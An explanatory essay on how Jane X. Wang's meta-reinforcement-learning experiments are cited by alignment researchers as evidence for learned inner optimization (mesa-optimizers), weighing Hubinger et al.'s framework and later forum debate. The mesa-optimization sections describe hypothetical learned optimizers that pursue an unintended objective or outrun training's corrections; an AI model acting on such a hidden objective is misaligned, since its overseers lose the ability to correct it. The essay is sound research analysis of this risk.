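# How Jane X. Wang's meta-reinforcement-learning results are cited as evidence for learned inner optimization

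## What did Wang and her colleagues find?

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains a neural network on many related tasks so that it can then learn new tasks of the same kind through its internal activity, without changing its weights (the connection strengths that training adjusts). Jane X. Wang of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is first author of two papers on the subject. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues showed the effect in simple games of chance and a visual task. Two years later, in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and five co-authors proposed a theory of the brain based on it.

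Neither paper is about AI safety. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, later cited them as evidence that training can turn a network into an optimizer itself. How well the experiments support that interpretation depends a good deal on how they worked.

### Reinforcement learning and recurrent networks

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns from rewards rather than worked examples. At each step it observes something of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which may be zero. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed, usually by giving each available action a probability. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on if it follows its policy. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) describes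 the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less.

Wang and her co-authors used an actor-critic algorithm, a standard reinforcement-learning method for training a neural network. The network's "actor" output gives the action probabilities, and its "critic" output estimates value. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make an action more likely when it brings more reward than the critic estimated, and less likely when it brings less. The adjustments are small and learning is slow. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) wrote in *RL²* that the best systems of the time needed nearly 40 days of continuous play to master one Atari game, compared with two hours for a human player.

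The other ingredient is a recurrent network, which carries information forward by feeding its activity at one time step into the next. Both papers used a common type called LSTM (long short-term memory), whose units keep their contents by default and have adjustable gates that control what enters and leaves.

### The set-up

At the start of each training episode, the experimenters draw a task at random from a fixed distribution, such as a pair of slot machines with unknown odds, and reset the network's activity. The reset erases what the network learned about the previous task, except for what is stored in the weights. At every step, the network receives its current observation (if the task has one), its last action and the reward for that action, and it produces the next action. The actor-critic algorithm uses the same rewards to adjust the weights towards the highest total reward over all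 steps and episodes. After training, the experimenters freeze the weights and present new tasks from the same distribution or a slightly altered one.

With the weights frozen, the actor-critic algorithm can no longer change the network, so any improvement during a test episode has to come from the network's activity. We can call the procedure that sets the weights the outer algorithm, and the procedure that the trained network carries out in its activity the inner algorithm.

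Duan and colleagues, who reached the same design independently at Berkeley and OpenAI and posted it the same month, explain most clearly why training would produce an inner algorithm. The best action differs from task to task, so no fixed habit earns much reward on average. An agent can do well only by acting on its evidence about which task it currently faces, so training it to earn reward also trains it to adjust its strategy using past actions and rewards.

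In 2016, Wang and colleagues credited the idea of learning through activity to Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell, who in 2001 trained a recurrent network on a series of different mathematical functions. At each step the network received an input and the correct answer for the previous input. After training, it could learn a new function while its weights stayed fixed. This was supervised learning, because the network was given the correct answers. Wang and colleagues instead gave their network its own last action and the resulting reward, so it had to find the right action by trial and error.

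### Bandits, with and without structure

The simplest tests were bandit tasks: repeated choice among options, or "arms", whose chances of paying out are unknown. The difficulty is to try each arm often enough to judge it without wasting too many pulls on bad ones. The usual measure of failure is cumulative regret, the expected reward lost by pulling worse arms. If $\mu^*$ is the expected reward of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm pulled at step $t$, the regret after $T$ pulls is

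$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}).$$

If one arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.5 to the regret, so an agent choosing at random would have an expected regret of 25 over 100 pulls.

In the first experiment, each of two arms had its own payout probability, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues trained a network of 48 LSTM units for 20,000 episodes of 100 trials each, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new episodes. They compared it with three hand-designed algorithms for such problems. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout for each arm from a distribution based on the results so far and pulls the arm with the highest draw. UCB (upper confidence bound) pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. Gittins indices score each arm in a way that is optimal given the right prior. The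 network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher regret than Gittins indices. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs, its performance fell to chance.

The published curves average the best 5 of 100 training configurations, chosen on half of the test episodes and plotted on the other half. They show what the method can achieve but give little evidence of how reliably it does so. Duan and colleagues, at another laboratory, got a similar result. Over 100 pulls on five arms, they measured an average total reward of 78.7 for their trained network, 78.3 for Gittins indices and 74.7 for Thompson sampling. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned less than Gittins, 438.9 against 463.7. They then trained the same architecture to copy the choices of the Gittins method, and it matched that method's performance. The network could therefore hold a better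 inner algorithm than RL had found for it, so the outer RL algorithm was the bottleneck.

Duan and colleagues worked mostly with unstructured tasks, while Wang's group was more interested in tasks with shared structure. They trained networks on pairs of bandit arms whose payout probabilities always summed to one, so each pull of one arm also gave information about the other. On these linked arms, the networks did about as well as Gittins indices and better than a network trained on independent arms. However, training on any of the linked distributions hurt performance on independent arms. Networks trained on easy pairs (0.1 and 0.9) or medium pairs (0.25 and 0.75) also did well on hard pairs (0.4 and 0.6), but training on hard pairs carried over poorly to the others. The network therefore learns a method fitted to its training tasks, and that fit can hurt its performance on other tasks.

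A task with eleven arms tested whether the network would give up immediate reward for information. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, which made it the worst choice on average, but its reward encoded the number of the arm that gave 5. Each episode lasted five pulls. An agent that tries the first ten arms in turn and stays with the best one if it finds it can expect a total of 11. An agent that pulls the eleventh arm first and then follows the clue can expect 20.55. The trained network used the second strategy, which Thompson sampling and UCB cannot do because they do not use links between arms. However, the eleventh arm was the informative one in every episode, so the outer algorithm could have trained the network to always pull it first. The network still had to work out in each episode which arm to pull next.

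### The two-step task

RL researchers distinguish two ways of learning from reward. A model-free learner stores how well its actions have turned out. A model-based learner also learns where actions lead and uses this to evaluate its options. Wang and colleagues gave their network a modified version of the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to tell the two apart. The agent picks one of two actions. The first action leads to state A three times in four and otherwise to state B; the second has the opposite odds. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and which state has the higher probability varies between episodes.

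If the agent takes the first action, reaches B by the rarer route and gets a reward, a model-free learner will tend to repeat that action, whereas a model-based learner will tend to switch to the second action, because B now looks good and the second action usually leads there. The trained network switched, and its behaviour followed the model-based pattern throughout, although the actor-critic algorithm that trained it is model-free.

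Wang and her colleagues were cautious about this result, the first paper's best-known hint of planning. They cite *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015), which showed by simulation that agents without any planning can produce the same pattern. One simulated agent treats the last trial as a cue and learns a fixed response to it, such as "after a reward in A, choose the first action". Another keeps a running estimate of which state is currently rewarding and uses a fixed rule to choose an action from that estimate. Wang and her colleagues wrote of the second possibility, a model-free system (one that does no planning) with a suitable representation of the task, that "we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates".

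### Learning from a single example

The last new experiment of 2016 adapted a classic study by the psychologist Harry Harlow. In 1949, Harlow gave monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, and replaced both objects after a few trials. With enough practice, the monkeys chose correctly from the second trial with each pair onward, whatever they had picked first. The simulated version showed the network two photographs on a screen, and the network had to turn its view towards one of them. The reward was 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. The test used photographs from a set of 1,000 that had not appeared in training.

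The networks that mastered the task behaved like Harlow's monkeys, choosing correctly from the second trial of each episode, but many networks did not master it. With the best configuration, 43% of training runs reached the performance ceiling when the network had two stacked LSTMs, and 26% when it had one. In the 2018 paper, which repeated the experiment with six trials per pair, Wang and colleagues trained 50 networks, of which 14 reached maximal performance. The learning curves in that paper average only those 14. Some of the failures may have little to do with learning to learn, since the network also had to discover how to keep the screen in view and fixate a cross before each choice, and early training often passed without any success. When the unrewarded picture changed on every trial, a network trained on this variant still did as well as before, so the successful networks are unlikely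 to have relied on a simpler strategy than associating each picture with its role.

### A theory of the prefrontal cortex

The 2018 paper is a work of neuroscience. Wang and Zeb Kurth-Nelson contributed equally to it, and Matthew Botvinick is the corresponding author. The three designed the simulations, and Wang and Kurth-Nelson ran and analysed them.

"Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system" starts from the standard account of dopamine. Bursts of dopamine resemble a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, and on this account they drive learning by changing the strength of synapses. Yet recordings from the prefrontal cortex show neurons that track recent actions, recent rewards and the current value of options, as if the region ran its own reinforcement learning algorithm in its firing patterns. Wang and colleagues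 proposed that dopamine slowly tunes the synapses of the prefrontal network over many tasks, and that the tuned network then learns each new task through its activity. In this proposal, dopamine-driven learning is the outer algorithm and prefrontal activity is the inner one.

In the theory, three conditions together suffice for the effect: a recurrent network that receives information about its actions and rewards, an RL procedure that adjusts the network's weights, and an environment that poses a series of related tasks. The 2016 paper has nearly the same list but counts the action and reward inputs as a separate item. A navigation experiment in that paper, taken from Piotr Mirowski and colleagues, illustrates the need for memory. A recurrent network took about 100 steps to find a hidden goal the first time and about 30 on later visits, while a network without recurrence did not speed up.

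Six simulations compared the theory with published data from people and animals. One tested volatility, or how often a bandit's odds change. When the odds change often, a good learner gives recent outcomes more weight, and human volunteers do this. The trained network did too, even though its weights were frozen. Wang and her colleagues fitted a simple rule to the network's choices, in which an estimate moves towards each new outcome by a fraction called the learning rate. The fitted rates rose in volatile periods and were orders of magnitude larger than the outer algorithm's learning rate of 0.00005. Because the outer rate scales changes to weights and the inner rate scales changes to an estimate, the size of the gap matters less than the fact that the inner rate changed with the environment while the outer rate stayed fixed. Inside the network, 37% of the units tracked volatility. When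 the researchers suppressed the two units that tracked it most closely, the measured learning rate dropped. This is better evidence that these units took part in the learning than a correlation would be.

Wang and her colleagues also examined prediction errors in another simulation of the two-step task. In the model, these errors depend on the network's own estimate of value, so they reflect anything it has learned about the task's structure. The researchers compared them with the errors of two reference algorithms on the same sequence of trials. The model-based algorithm's errors explained 89% of their variance (r² = 0.89), and the model-free algorithm's explained almost none (5.8 × 10⁻⁷). But the two algorithms' errors overlap, and the second figure covers only the part of the model-free errors that the model-based errors could not explain. An analysis of the network's choices over several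 past trials ruled out the strategy of treating the last trial as a cue. The researchers acknowledge that it did not rule out a running estimate of which state gives reward, which the model-based reference algorithm itself kept.

Experiments on animals have since given the theory some support. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) used light to block a form of synaptic change in one prefrontal region of mice. The mice's learning strategy then improved more slowly over weeks of sessions, but expert mice could still learn from trial to trial, as one would expect if the fast learning happens in neural activity. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) recorded from another prefrontal region in four rats as the animals learned a rule about how rewards run out and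 recover. The neurons' joint activity changed as the rats learned the rule, though the recordings cannot show which synapses were responsible.

### What the authors mean by a second algorithm

Alignment writers later cited a claim from the abstract of the 2016 paper, in which Wang and colleagues describe a system trained with one RL algorithm "whose recurrent dynamics implement a second, quite separate RL procedure". They count the inner procedure as RL because it balances exploration against exploitation and improves the agent's policy in response to reward; the 2018 paper adds that it maintains estimates of value. They call it separate because it keeps working when the outer algorithm has stopped and can differ from the outer algorithm in how it explores and how fast it learns. The outer algorithm produces the inner one, though, and the training tasks determine its form.

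They also write that the result "emerges naturally from the setup rather than being specially engineered". That is true of the inner algorithm, which nobody wrote, but the experimenters did set up the conditions for it. They fed the reward back into the network, reset its activity between tasks and chose tasks on which only an agent that learns can score well. Duan and colleagues say outright that they set out to obtain a learning algorithm by training.

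Neither paper establishes, step by step, what the inner algorithm is. The evidence comes from the networks' behaviour, from simple models fitted to that behaviour and from variables that the authors could read out of the units. In a 2016 bandit task with drifting odds, a simple learning rule described the network's choices well but not perfectly, and the authors concluded that the network was doing something slightly different. Neither paper claims that the network has an objective distinct from the reward it was trained on. On planning, Wang and her colleagues expect in the 2016 paper that meta-RL on varied but structured tasks will tend to produce procedures in "a grey area between model-free and model-based RL".

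## How do alignment writers use the two papers?

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training will produce a network that is itself an optimizer, and what such a network would optimize for. They introduced the terms used in the argument and cited Wang's 2016 paper and Duan's as the closest thing to a real example of such a network.

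Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Training algorithms qualify because they search through possible weights, and planning programs qualify because they search through possible plans. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call the training process the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" serves as the opposite of "meta"). Training selects for the base objective, while the network searches for options that score high on its own objective, called the mesa-objective.

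Whether something is an optimizer in this sense depends on its internal structure, so good results alone cannot show that it is one. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no search, because the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, training can give a network habits that earn a high reward without the network ever comparing its options.

Alignment writers care about the difference between the training objective and the mesa-objective because nobody writes the mesa-objective. Suppose designers reward an agent for reaching doors, and every door in the training mazes is red. The agent could learn to search for routes to red things. It would do well in training, but in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it would navigate skilfully to the wrong place. Alignment writers call the problem of making the two objectives match the inner alignment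 problem.

In 2019, learned inner optimization was mostly a prediction. Alignment writers expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than any that then existed. They also thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one, because researchers understood little of what happened inside networks and had no precise general definition of an optimizer. They were therefore unusually interested in experiments in which a network seemed to contain its own learning algorithm.

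### The 2019 citation

Hubinger and colleagues first mention the experiments in a footnote about a network that might learn to plan entirely through training, including the internal optimization steps. They make the modest claim that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms, citing Duan and colleagues and Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues. The latter trained a network to improve the process of gradient descent. Soon afterwards, Hubinger and colleagues use the Andrychowicz paper as an example of meta-optimization, in which optimizing is itself the task, and set that aside as a different subject. They are concerned with networks that become optimizers because optimizing helps with some other task.

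In the better-known passage, from their survey of related work, they write that Wang and her co-authors "claim to have produced a neural network that implements its own optimization procedure", and that this sort of research seems closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other in machine learning. They use "claim" to attribute the result to Wang's group without endorsing it, and they stop short of calling the networks mesa-optimizers.

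However, Wang's group made a slightly different claim. In 2016 they called the inner algorithm a second RL procedure, or a learning algorithm, and used the phrase "optimization procedures" only for other people's research, including Andrychowicz's. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers, so calling the inner algorithm an optimizer is natural for them. But their reason is that learning algorithms search through possible weights, and the inner algorithm in Wang's experiments changes no weights. Calling it an optimizer makes it easy to miss the separate question of whether it searches through anything else.

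Neither of Wang's two papers discusses mesa-optimization, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced after both appeared. A later paper with Wang and Botvinick among its authors, *Meta-learned models of cognition*, presents meta-learning as a way to construct Bayes-optimal learning algorithms, which make the best possible use of evidence given how common each kind of task is. Bayes-optimality describes how well an algorithm learns but doesn't specify how it does so.

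Hubinger and colleagues also report that Wang's group argues from the network's ability to solve "extremely varied environments" without retraining. They are right about retraining, since the argument rests on the frozen weights, but they exaggerate the variety. Wang and colleagues described their training tasks as related problems, such as a series of bandits "varying only in their parameterization", meaning the same game with different odds. They trained separate networks for separate experiments, so no network had to handle both slot machines and photographs. A network trained on bandits with linked arms also did worse when the arms were independent, which is a small change in the task.

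Duan and colleagues came somewhat closer to varied environments. Besides bandits, they used random worlds with ten states and five actions, where the rewards and the effects of actions varied between worlds. With ten episodes in each world, their network earned more reward than the best hand-designed algorithm they tested (156.2 against 150.2). With a hundred episodes, the best hand-designed algorithm was ahead (1973.9 against 1913.7). These results are good support for the footnote's claim that recurrent networks can learn useful algorithms, though all the worlds had the same size and came from the same distribution.

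### Diversity and memory

The exaggeration matters because diversity does a lot of work in the 2019 argument. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate its role with a small model. Suppose an environment can present $N$ situations, each calling for a completely different policy. Let $P$ be the total amount of optimization that training can supply, $x$ the amount that the trained network does for itself in each situation, and $f(x)$ the part of $P$ needed to produce a network that can do that much. The rest of the training goes into ready-made habits and has to cover all $N$ situations. The optimization behind the network's behaviour in any one situation is then

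$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x,$$

and the model assumes that training selects the $x$ that makes this largest. As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks, and a network that works things out on the spot gains the advantage. They call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

Wang's bandit experiments hardly test the prediction that more diverse environments favour internal search. They look like a test of it because the odds change in every episode and the agent can't retrain. But only two policies can be best in a two-armed bandit, always pulling the left arm or always pulling the right, and an agent that knew which arm paid more would have nothing left to work out. The agent needs to adapt because it lacks that information, whereas the model behind the prediction concerns the number of different policies that training would otherwise have to prepare in advance. The experiments do show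 that training produces adaptation when a task hides something the agent needs to know.

Hubinger and colleagues also expect memory to favour mesa-optimizers, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to compute. Their simple example is a recurrent network. They then imagine a network that keeps information from one episode to the next and call it "completely hypothetical". Yet Duan and colleagues, whom they cite, had built a network in 2016 that keeps its internal state across episodes. In one test, an agent had several episodes in the same maze with the target in the same place, so it could explore in the first and go straight to the target in later ones. The trained agents used what they had learned in earlier episodes.

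Much of this contradiction comes from two meanings of "episode". Wang's group uses "episode" for a whole task, such as 100 pulls on one pair of arms, and "trial" for each pull. Duan and colleagues use "trial" for a whole task and "episode" for each of the several parts that make it up, which in their bandit experiments are single pulls.

Hubinger and colleagues do not define the word, but a later passage suggests they meant longer-lasting memory. They worry that a mesa-optimizer with memory across episodes could build on its earlier thinking faster than training corrects its objective. Duan's design, known as RL², gives a network little opportunity to do this. According to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RL² updates the weights only once every K episodes. After those episodes the next task starts from a blank state, so nothing can build up in the network's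 activity over the course of training. "Completely hypothetical" was too strong a description of memory across episodes of one task, but RL² does not have the longer-lasting memory that would make their worry pressing.

### A stronger claim in 2020

Matthew Botvinick, who was senior author on the 2018 paper, gave a less guarded account in a 2020 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Matt Botvinick*. He recalled that the effect had seemed "almost magical" when the group first began to realise what was going on. He liked that nobody had to design a special meta-learning algorithm. He thought that an inner learning algorithm will appear, and that "you can't stop it", given memory, reinforcement learning and a series of related tasks.

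Later that year Adam Scholl discussed the interview and the 2018 paper together in a post for alignment readers. He considered the work a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization and tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce it. By his account, the researchers had not set out to train networks that would become reinforcement learners, and they seemed to expect the same result wherever some very general conditions held. He found this alarming. Several readers, including Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, objected that the networks' behaviour is not evidence of search inside them.

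The account of how the result came about is also open to question. In 2016 Wang and colleagues presented their method as an extension of Hochreiter's to reinforcement learning, and described the key idea as training a recurrent network so that it comes to run its own RL procedure. Hubinger and colleagues understood it the same way and cited the paper as a case of researchers "attempting to make use of mesa-optimization". Botvinick may well be right that the group was surprised when it first noticed the effect, but by the time of the published experiments its members were looking for it and chose their tasks accordingly.

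Hubinger and colleagues warn separately that a network may become an optimizer when nobody intended it to, and that a network that is an optimizer may pursue the wrong objective. An experiment designed to produce an inner algorithm, such as Wang's, can show that training is able to find one, but it gives little idea of how often training would do so when nobody had arranged the tasks for that purpose.

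Scholl could have made a better case with the navigation agents of Piotr Mirowski and colleagues, who did not present their work as meta-learning. Their agent still found a hidden goal much faster on later visits than on the first. Wang and colleagues reinterpreted this as meta-RL, and added that other recurrent agents trained on navigation tasks with changing layouts or goals were "almost certain" to involve the same kind of learning. So the effect did appear in research with another aim. But the agent had learned to remember where the goal was and go back there, which is very different from the dangerous kind of optimizer Scholl had in mind.

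"You can't stop it" also overstates the experimental results. Withholding the reward from the network's inputs did stop it in the bandit tasks. Botvinick did not mention that input when he summarized the conditions, and Scholl's list omits it too. In the task modelled on Harlow's monkey experiments, most training runs fell short even with every condition in place.

Botvinick cited an earlier project, which used a different kind of memory with separate slots, as another example of reinforcement learning producing the effect. Wang and colleagues say that project used supervised learning. If anything, this makes the effect more general than Botvinick described, since a network with memory can learn to learn from correct answers as well as from rewards.

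### The argument from the brain

Scholl's most interesting argument starts from the theory of Wang and colleagues that dopamine trains a second learner in the prefrontal cortex. Neuroscientists associate the same region with planning, which looks like search. If both ideas are correct, one learning algorithm in the human brain has produced another that searches. Humans are also the only general intelligence we know of. Scholl therefore thought it more likely that highly capable artificial learners would develop inner optimizers, even if Wang's small networks had not.

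Hubinger and colleagues had also used the human brain as an example, but with evolution as the base optimizer and the whole brain as the mesa-optimizer. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, but people pursue other things, and some choose not to have children. They offered this as an "evocative analogy" that would not survive intense scrutiny. Scholl places both optimizers within one brain, where the outer one works over a lifetime and has a known chemical signal. That is closer to how engineers train a network, but it depends on a particular theory of the prefrontal cortex.

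Hattori and colleagues' mouse experiments give the theory some support, but they did not test dopamine's role in it, because the researchers blocked the synaptic change and left the dopamine signal alone. The task also did not require planning. The mice chose between two spouts whose odds of giving water switched every 60 to 80 trials, and they could do well by tracking which spout had recently given water.

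The same study gives a reason not to treat the networks and the brain as interchangeable. Once a spout held water, it stayed loaded until the mouse licked it, so the longer a side went unchosen, the more likely it was to hold water. Recurrent networks trained on the task learned to exploit this by switching sides, but the mice did not. Hattori and colleagues say they never intended the network as an accurate model of the brain.

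The argument is weakest when it moves from claims about learning to claims about search. The prefrontal cortex helps people plan, but that does not show that dopamine-driven training created the ability. The machinery for planning might have evolved, with dopamine adjusting only what people plan for. In that case, search would be built into the brain, and the brain would give no reason to expect training to produce search on its own.

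Scholl raised a puzzle about his own argument. If brains normally contain inner optimizers, one would expect their objectives to go badly wrong fairly often, yet people do not regularly suffer catastrophic failures of inner alignment, by which he meant conflicts within a single brain that end in death. The most plausible candidate he could find was anorexia. He suggested that the systems involved might be too weak to do much damage, or that the brain might have a protective mechanism that AI researchers could learn from.

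Readers of the post offered other answers. One pointed out that an inner learner with the wrong goals need not look dysfunctional, because food, safety and allies are useful for almost any goal. Another thought that the speed of correction explained the difference. Evolution needs many generations to respond to changed circumstances, whereas dopamine could retrain a prefrontal network within days, before its habits drifted far from what the rest of the brain rewards. If so, we would expect milder problems, such as older people having skills that suit the world as it used to be.

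Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain from an AI safety perspective, thought "mesa-optimizer" a poor description of anything below the level of evolution and preferred "steered optimizer". In the standard picture of mesa-optimization, the network runs on its own once training ends, whereas the brain's reward system keeps sending signals to the learner for as long as the person lives. Byrnes also doubted that training would produce a competitive optimizer at all when engineers could program one. His example was the Go program AlphaGo, which searches through possible moves because DeepMind wrote the search. He admitted that he had not read the 2018 paper very carefully.

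Scholl replied that he was interested in the inner learner in Wang's model because it kept learning after the reward signal from the outer one had stopped. This confuses two uses of reward. Freezing the weights stops reward from changing them, but the network still receives reward as an input. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, a summary for DeepMind's website with the same title as the paper, similarly describe dopamine as carrying information about the task to the prefrontal network as well as adjusting connections. On this point the model is closer to Byrnes's description than Scholl allowed, since even the frozen network is guided by a reward it does not control.

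Steering of this kind would not keep the inner learner's goals aligned forever. Byrnes gave the example of a writer who enjoys a clever turn of phrase. The pleasure may begin as a stand-in for other people's approval, which Byrnes considered innately rewarding. If the phrases never impress anyone, the writer may eventually give them up. A hermit writing a book gets no such correction and could go on polishing phrases for years.

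## Do the results show search or goals inside the network?

The readers who objected to Adam Scholl's post accepted that Wang's networks keep learning after their weights are frozen. They doubted that this reveals anything about internal search, which a network must perform to be a mesa-optimizer.

### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that the result should not have surprised anyone who knows basic reinforcement learning (RL). In a bandit task, the agent isn't told which arm gives the most reward, so the best policy has to depend on past rewards. RL tends to find policies close to the best one, so we should expect a network trained on bandits to try the arms and then stick with the most rewarding one. Since the experiment turned out as expected, it gives us no reason to change our minds. Shah accepted calling this behaviour a learning algorithm, but thought "conditioning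 on observations" described it equally well.

The 2016 experiments strengthen his first premise. In the bandit tasks, Wang and colleagues had the outer algorithm process a whole episode at a time, so the weights stayed constant during each training episode. The network therefore had to adapt through its activity from the start, and freezing the weights for the test removed nothing it had relied on within an episode.

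The second premise has more exceptions, and Shah listed several. Rewards may be too rare to learn from, training may get stuck, and researchers often need many tricks to make RL work. But bandit problems provide plenty of data and are easy by RL standards, so Shah would have found it odd to expect failure there. One reader suggested that people who know little about RL could still reasonably learn something from the result, and Shah agreed.

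Even if both premises hold, they show only that the result was unsurprising, and an unsurprising result can still be evidence for mesa-optimization. Shah's objection therefore also depends on his further claim that we cannot tell from good behaviour in the training environment whether the weights encode a search or a set of memorized responses. Evan Hubinger took the same view, writing in 2020 that nothing in Scholl's post was new to him and that the result was not evidence about the internal structure of models.

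Scholl could not see how this fitted with the 2019 paper, where Hubinger and his co-authors had called such research the closest to producing mesa-optimizers. The two statements are compatible, because the research that comes closest may still not produce one. Hubinger and his co-authors also took no position in the paper on whether existing systems were mesa-optimizers, because it is so hard to tell whether a network is searching. Hubinger pointed to both passages and added that he thought Duan's RL² was a better example than the 2018 paper.

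Scholl suspected that the usual idea of search was too narrow, and joked that he had become a "search panpsychist", someone who sees search nearly everywhere. Shah replied that if search is defined that broadly, any generally intelligent policy trained by RL would be a mesa-optimizer by definition, because it would have to be able to learn quickly. Wang's results would then give no further reason to expect mesa-optimization in such systems.

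### A bandit that needs only a counter

Before Shah joined the discussion, another reader, Nevan Wichers, suggested how a network could do well without search. Ninety percent of the time, it could pick the image that had brought the most reward over the last ten steps, and otherwise it could pick at random. A network following this rule would never evaluate its possible actions against an objective.

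The "medium" bandit from 2016 shows how little an agent may need. One arm pays with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and at the start each arm is equally likely to be the better one. A win on arm 1 is three times as likely if arm 1 is the better arm, and so is a loss on arm 2. Each of these outcomes multiplies the odds that arm 1 is better by 3, while a loss on arm 1 or a win on arm 2 divides them by 3. If $n$ is the number of outcomes that favour arm 1 minus the number that favour arm 2, then

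$$\frac{P(\text{arm 1 is better})}{P(\text{arm 2 is better})} = 3^{n}.$$

The agent only needs to remember the count $n$. A count of 2 means the odds are 9 to 1 that arm 1 is better. The agent pulls arm 1 when the count is positive, arm 2 when it is negative, and either one when it is zero. A more complex strategy would do no better, because both arms are equally informative and the agent never has to give up reward to learn.

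Each pull's outcome favors the better arm with probability 0.75, so after one pull the agent picks the better arm 75% of the time. After three pulls it picks correctly if at least two of the outcomes favored the better arm, which has probability $0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.84$. After five pulls the probability is about 0.90. Over an episode of 100 pulls, the agent pulls the worse arm about twice on average. It does this without search or weight changes, and its expected regret is about 1, compared with 25 for an agent that chooses at random.

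A network of 48 LSTM units has ample capacity for such a counter. Good scores on this task don't show whether the network used one or did something more elaborate.

### The replies

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, answered that networks trained this way approximate Bayes-optimal inference, which is more than repeating the winning choice. Some of the 2016 results support this. When the odds drifted during an episode, the network of Wang and colleagues had lower regret than a simple learning rule with the best possible fixed learning rate, because it adjusted how much weight it gave to recent outcomes, which Wichers's rule could not do. But the counter in the medium bandit is exactly Bayes-optimal, and it doesn't search. Gwern's reply therefore shows that the networks can be more sophisticated than Wichers's example, but not that they are mesa-optimizers.

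Scholl replied that the two-step experiment looks like evidence of planning. He attributed it to OpenAI, and seems to have credited the RL² paper with several sentences by Wang and colleagues, including the description of planning by looking ahead. The error matters because Scholl was appealing to a second laboratory for support, but the experiment came from Wang's own group, whose members suspected that their network did no planning.

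Akam and colleagues had already imitated planning in this kind of task with a running estimate of which state is rewarding. In Wang's version, a counter can keep that estimate. A reward in state A is nine times as likely when A is the good state as when it isn't, so one outcome moves the odds from even to 9 to 1. A fixed rule can then pick the action from the estimate.

Scholl also found it hard to imagine how Duan's maze agents could find their targets so quickly without searching for them. The agents do search the maze by moving around it, but that is different from a search carried out inside the network. An agent could explore a maze efficiently by following good habits, such as avoiding corridors it has already visited.

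### Search and control

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, had distinguished between selection and control. A selection process searches through possibilities and picks one. A control process, like a thermostat or a missile guidance system, continually acts to bring its target closer and cannot take back an action to try another. Demski read Wichers as saying that Wang's networks might be controllers. He thought inner optimizers that search were probably the most worrying, because they could model the world, including their training process, and use that model to plan.

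He did not think this made inner learning harmless. A system that learns can adapt to new situations and produce behaviour that nobody anticipated more easily than a fixed collection of heuristics can. Demski had at first described Scholl's post as significant evidence that mesa-optimization is common. After the objections he revised this to a small amount of evidence, and admitted that he had not read the paper to see what the researchers did. He was still more worried about inner alignment than before, but he said this was because he had thought harder about the problem.

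The commenter Vaniver questioned how much the distinction matters. Someone who cannot do calculus may still get very good answers from well-tuned linear estimates, and similarly, a network made entirely of control processes might approximate a search quite well. If so, the absence of search would not guarantee safety, but it would still undermine citing Wang's results as an example of mesa-optimization, since the 2019 definition requires search.

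### Looking ahead or looking up the answer

In harder bandits the best policy does seem to call for search. When the two arms are independent, an agent has to remember the wins and losses on each arm, and it has to weigh reward now against information that will be useful later. If $s$ is the current tally of wins and losses, the value of pulling arm $a$ is

$$Q(a,s) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid a,s)\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(a',s')\right],$$

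where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the tally after that reward, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After the last pull, the value is zero. An agent that worked this out before every pull would be searching through possible futures, as a mesa-optimizer does.

Even perfect behaviour cannot show that an agent searches, because an agent could make the same choices by looking them up in a table. A game of 20 pulls on a two-armed bandit has about a trillion possible sequences of choices and outcomes, but only 8,855 tallies of each arm's wins and losses at which the agent has to choose. Somebody can calculate the best arm for each tally in advance and give the agent the table. Training might likewise leave a network with good responses to each tally but no procedure for deriving them.

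*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), by Ortega, Jane X. Wang and colleagues, gives a theory of what such training produces. During training the network is never told which task it faces, so it does best on average by weighing every possible task by its probability given the evidence so far, as Bayes' rule prescribes. If training succeeds fully, the network behaves as if it applied the rule, although nobody programmed it to and it may never calculate the probabilities explicitly. Its activity must then hold a sufficient statistic, which is a summary of the past that contains everything relevant to the task, such as the count $n$.

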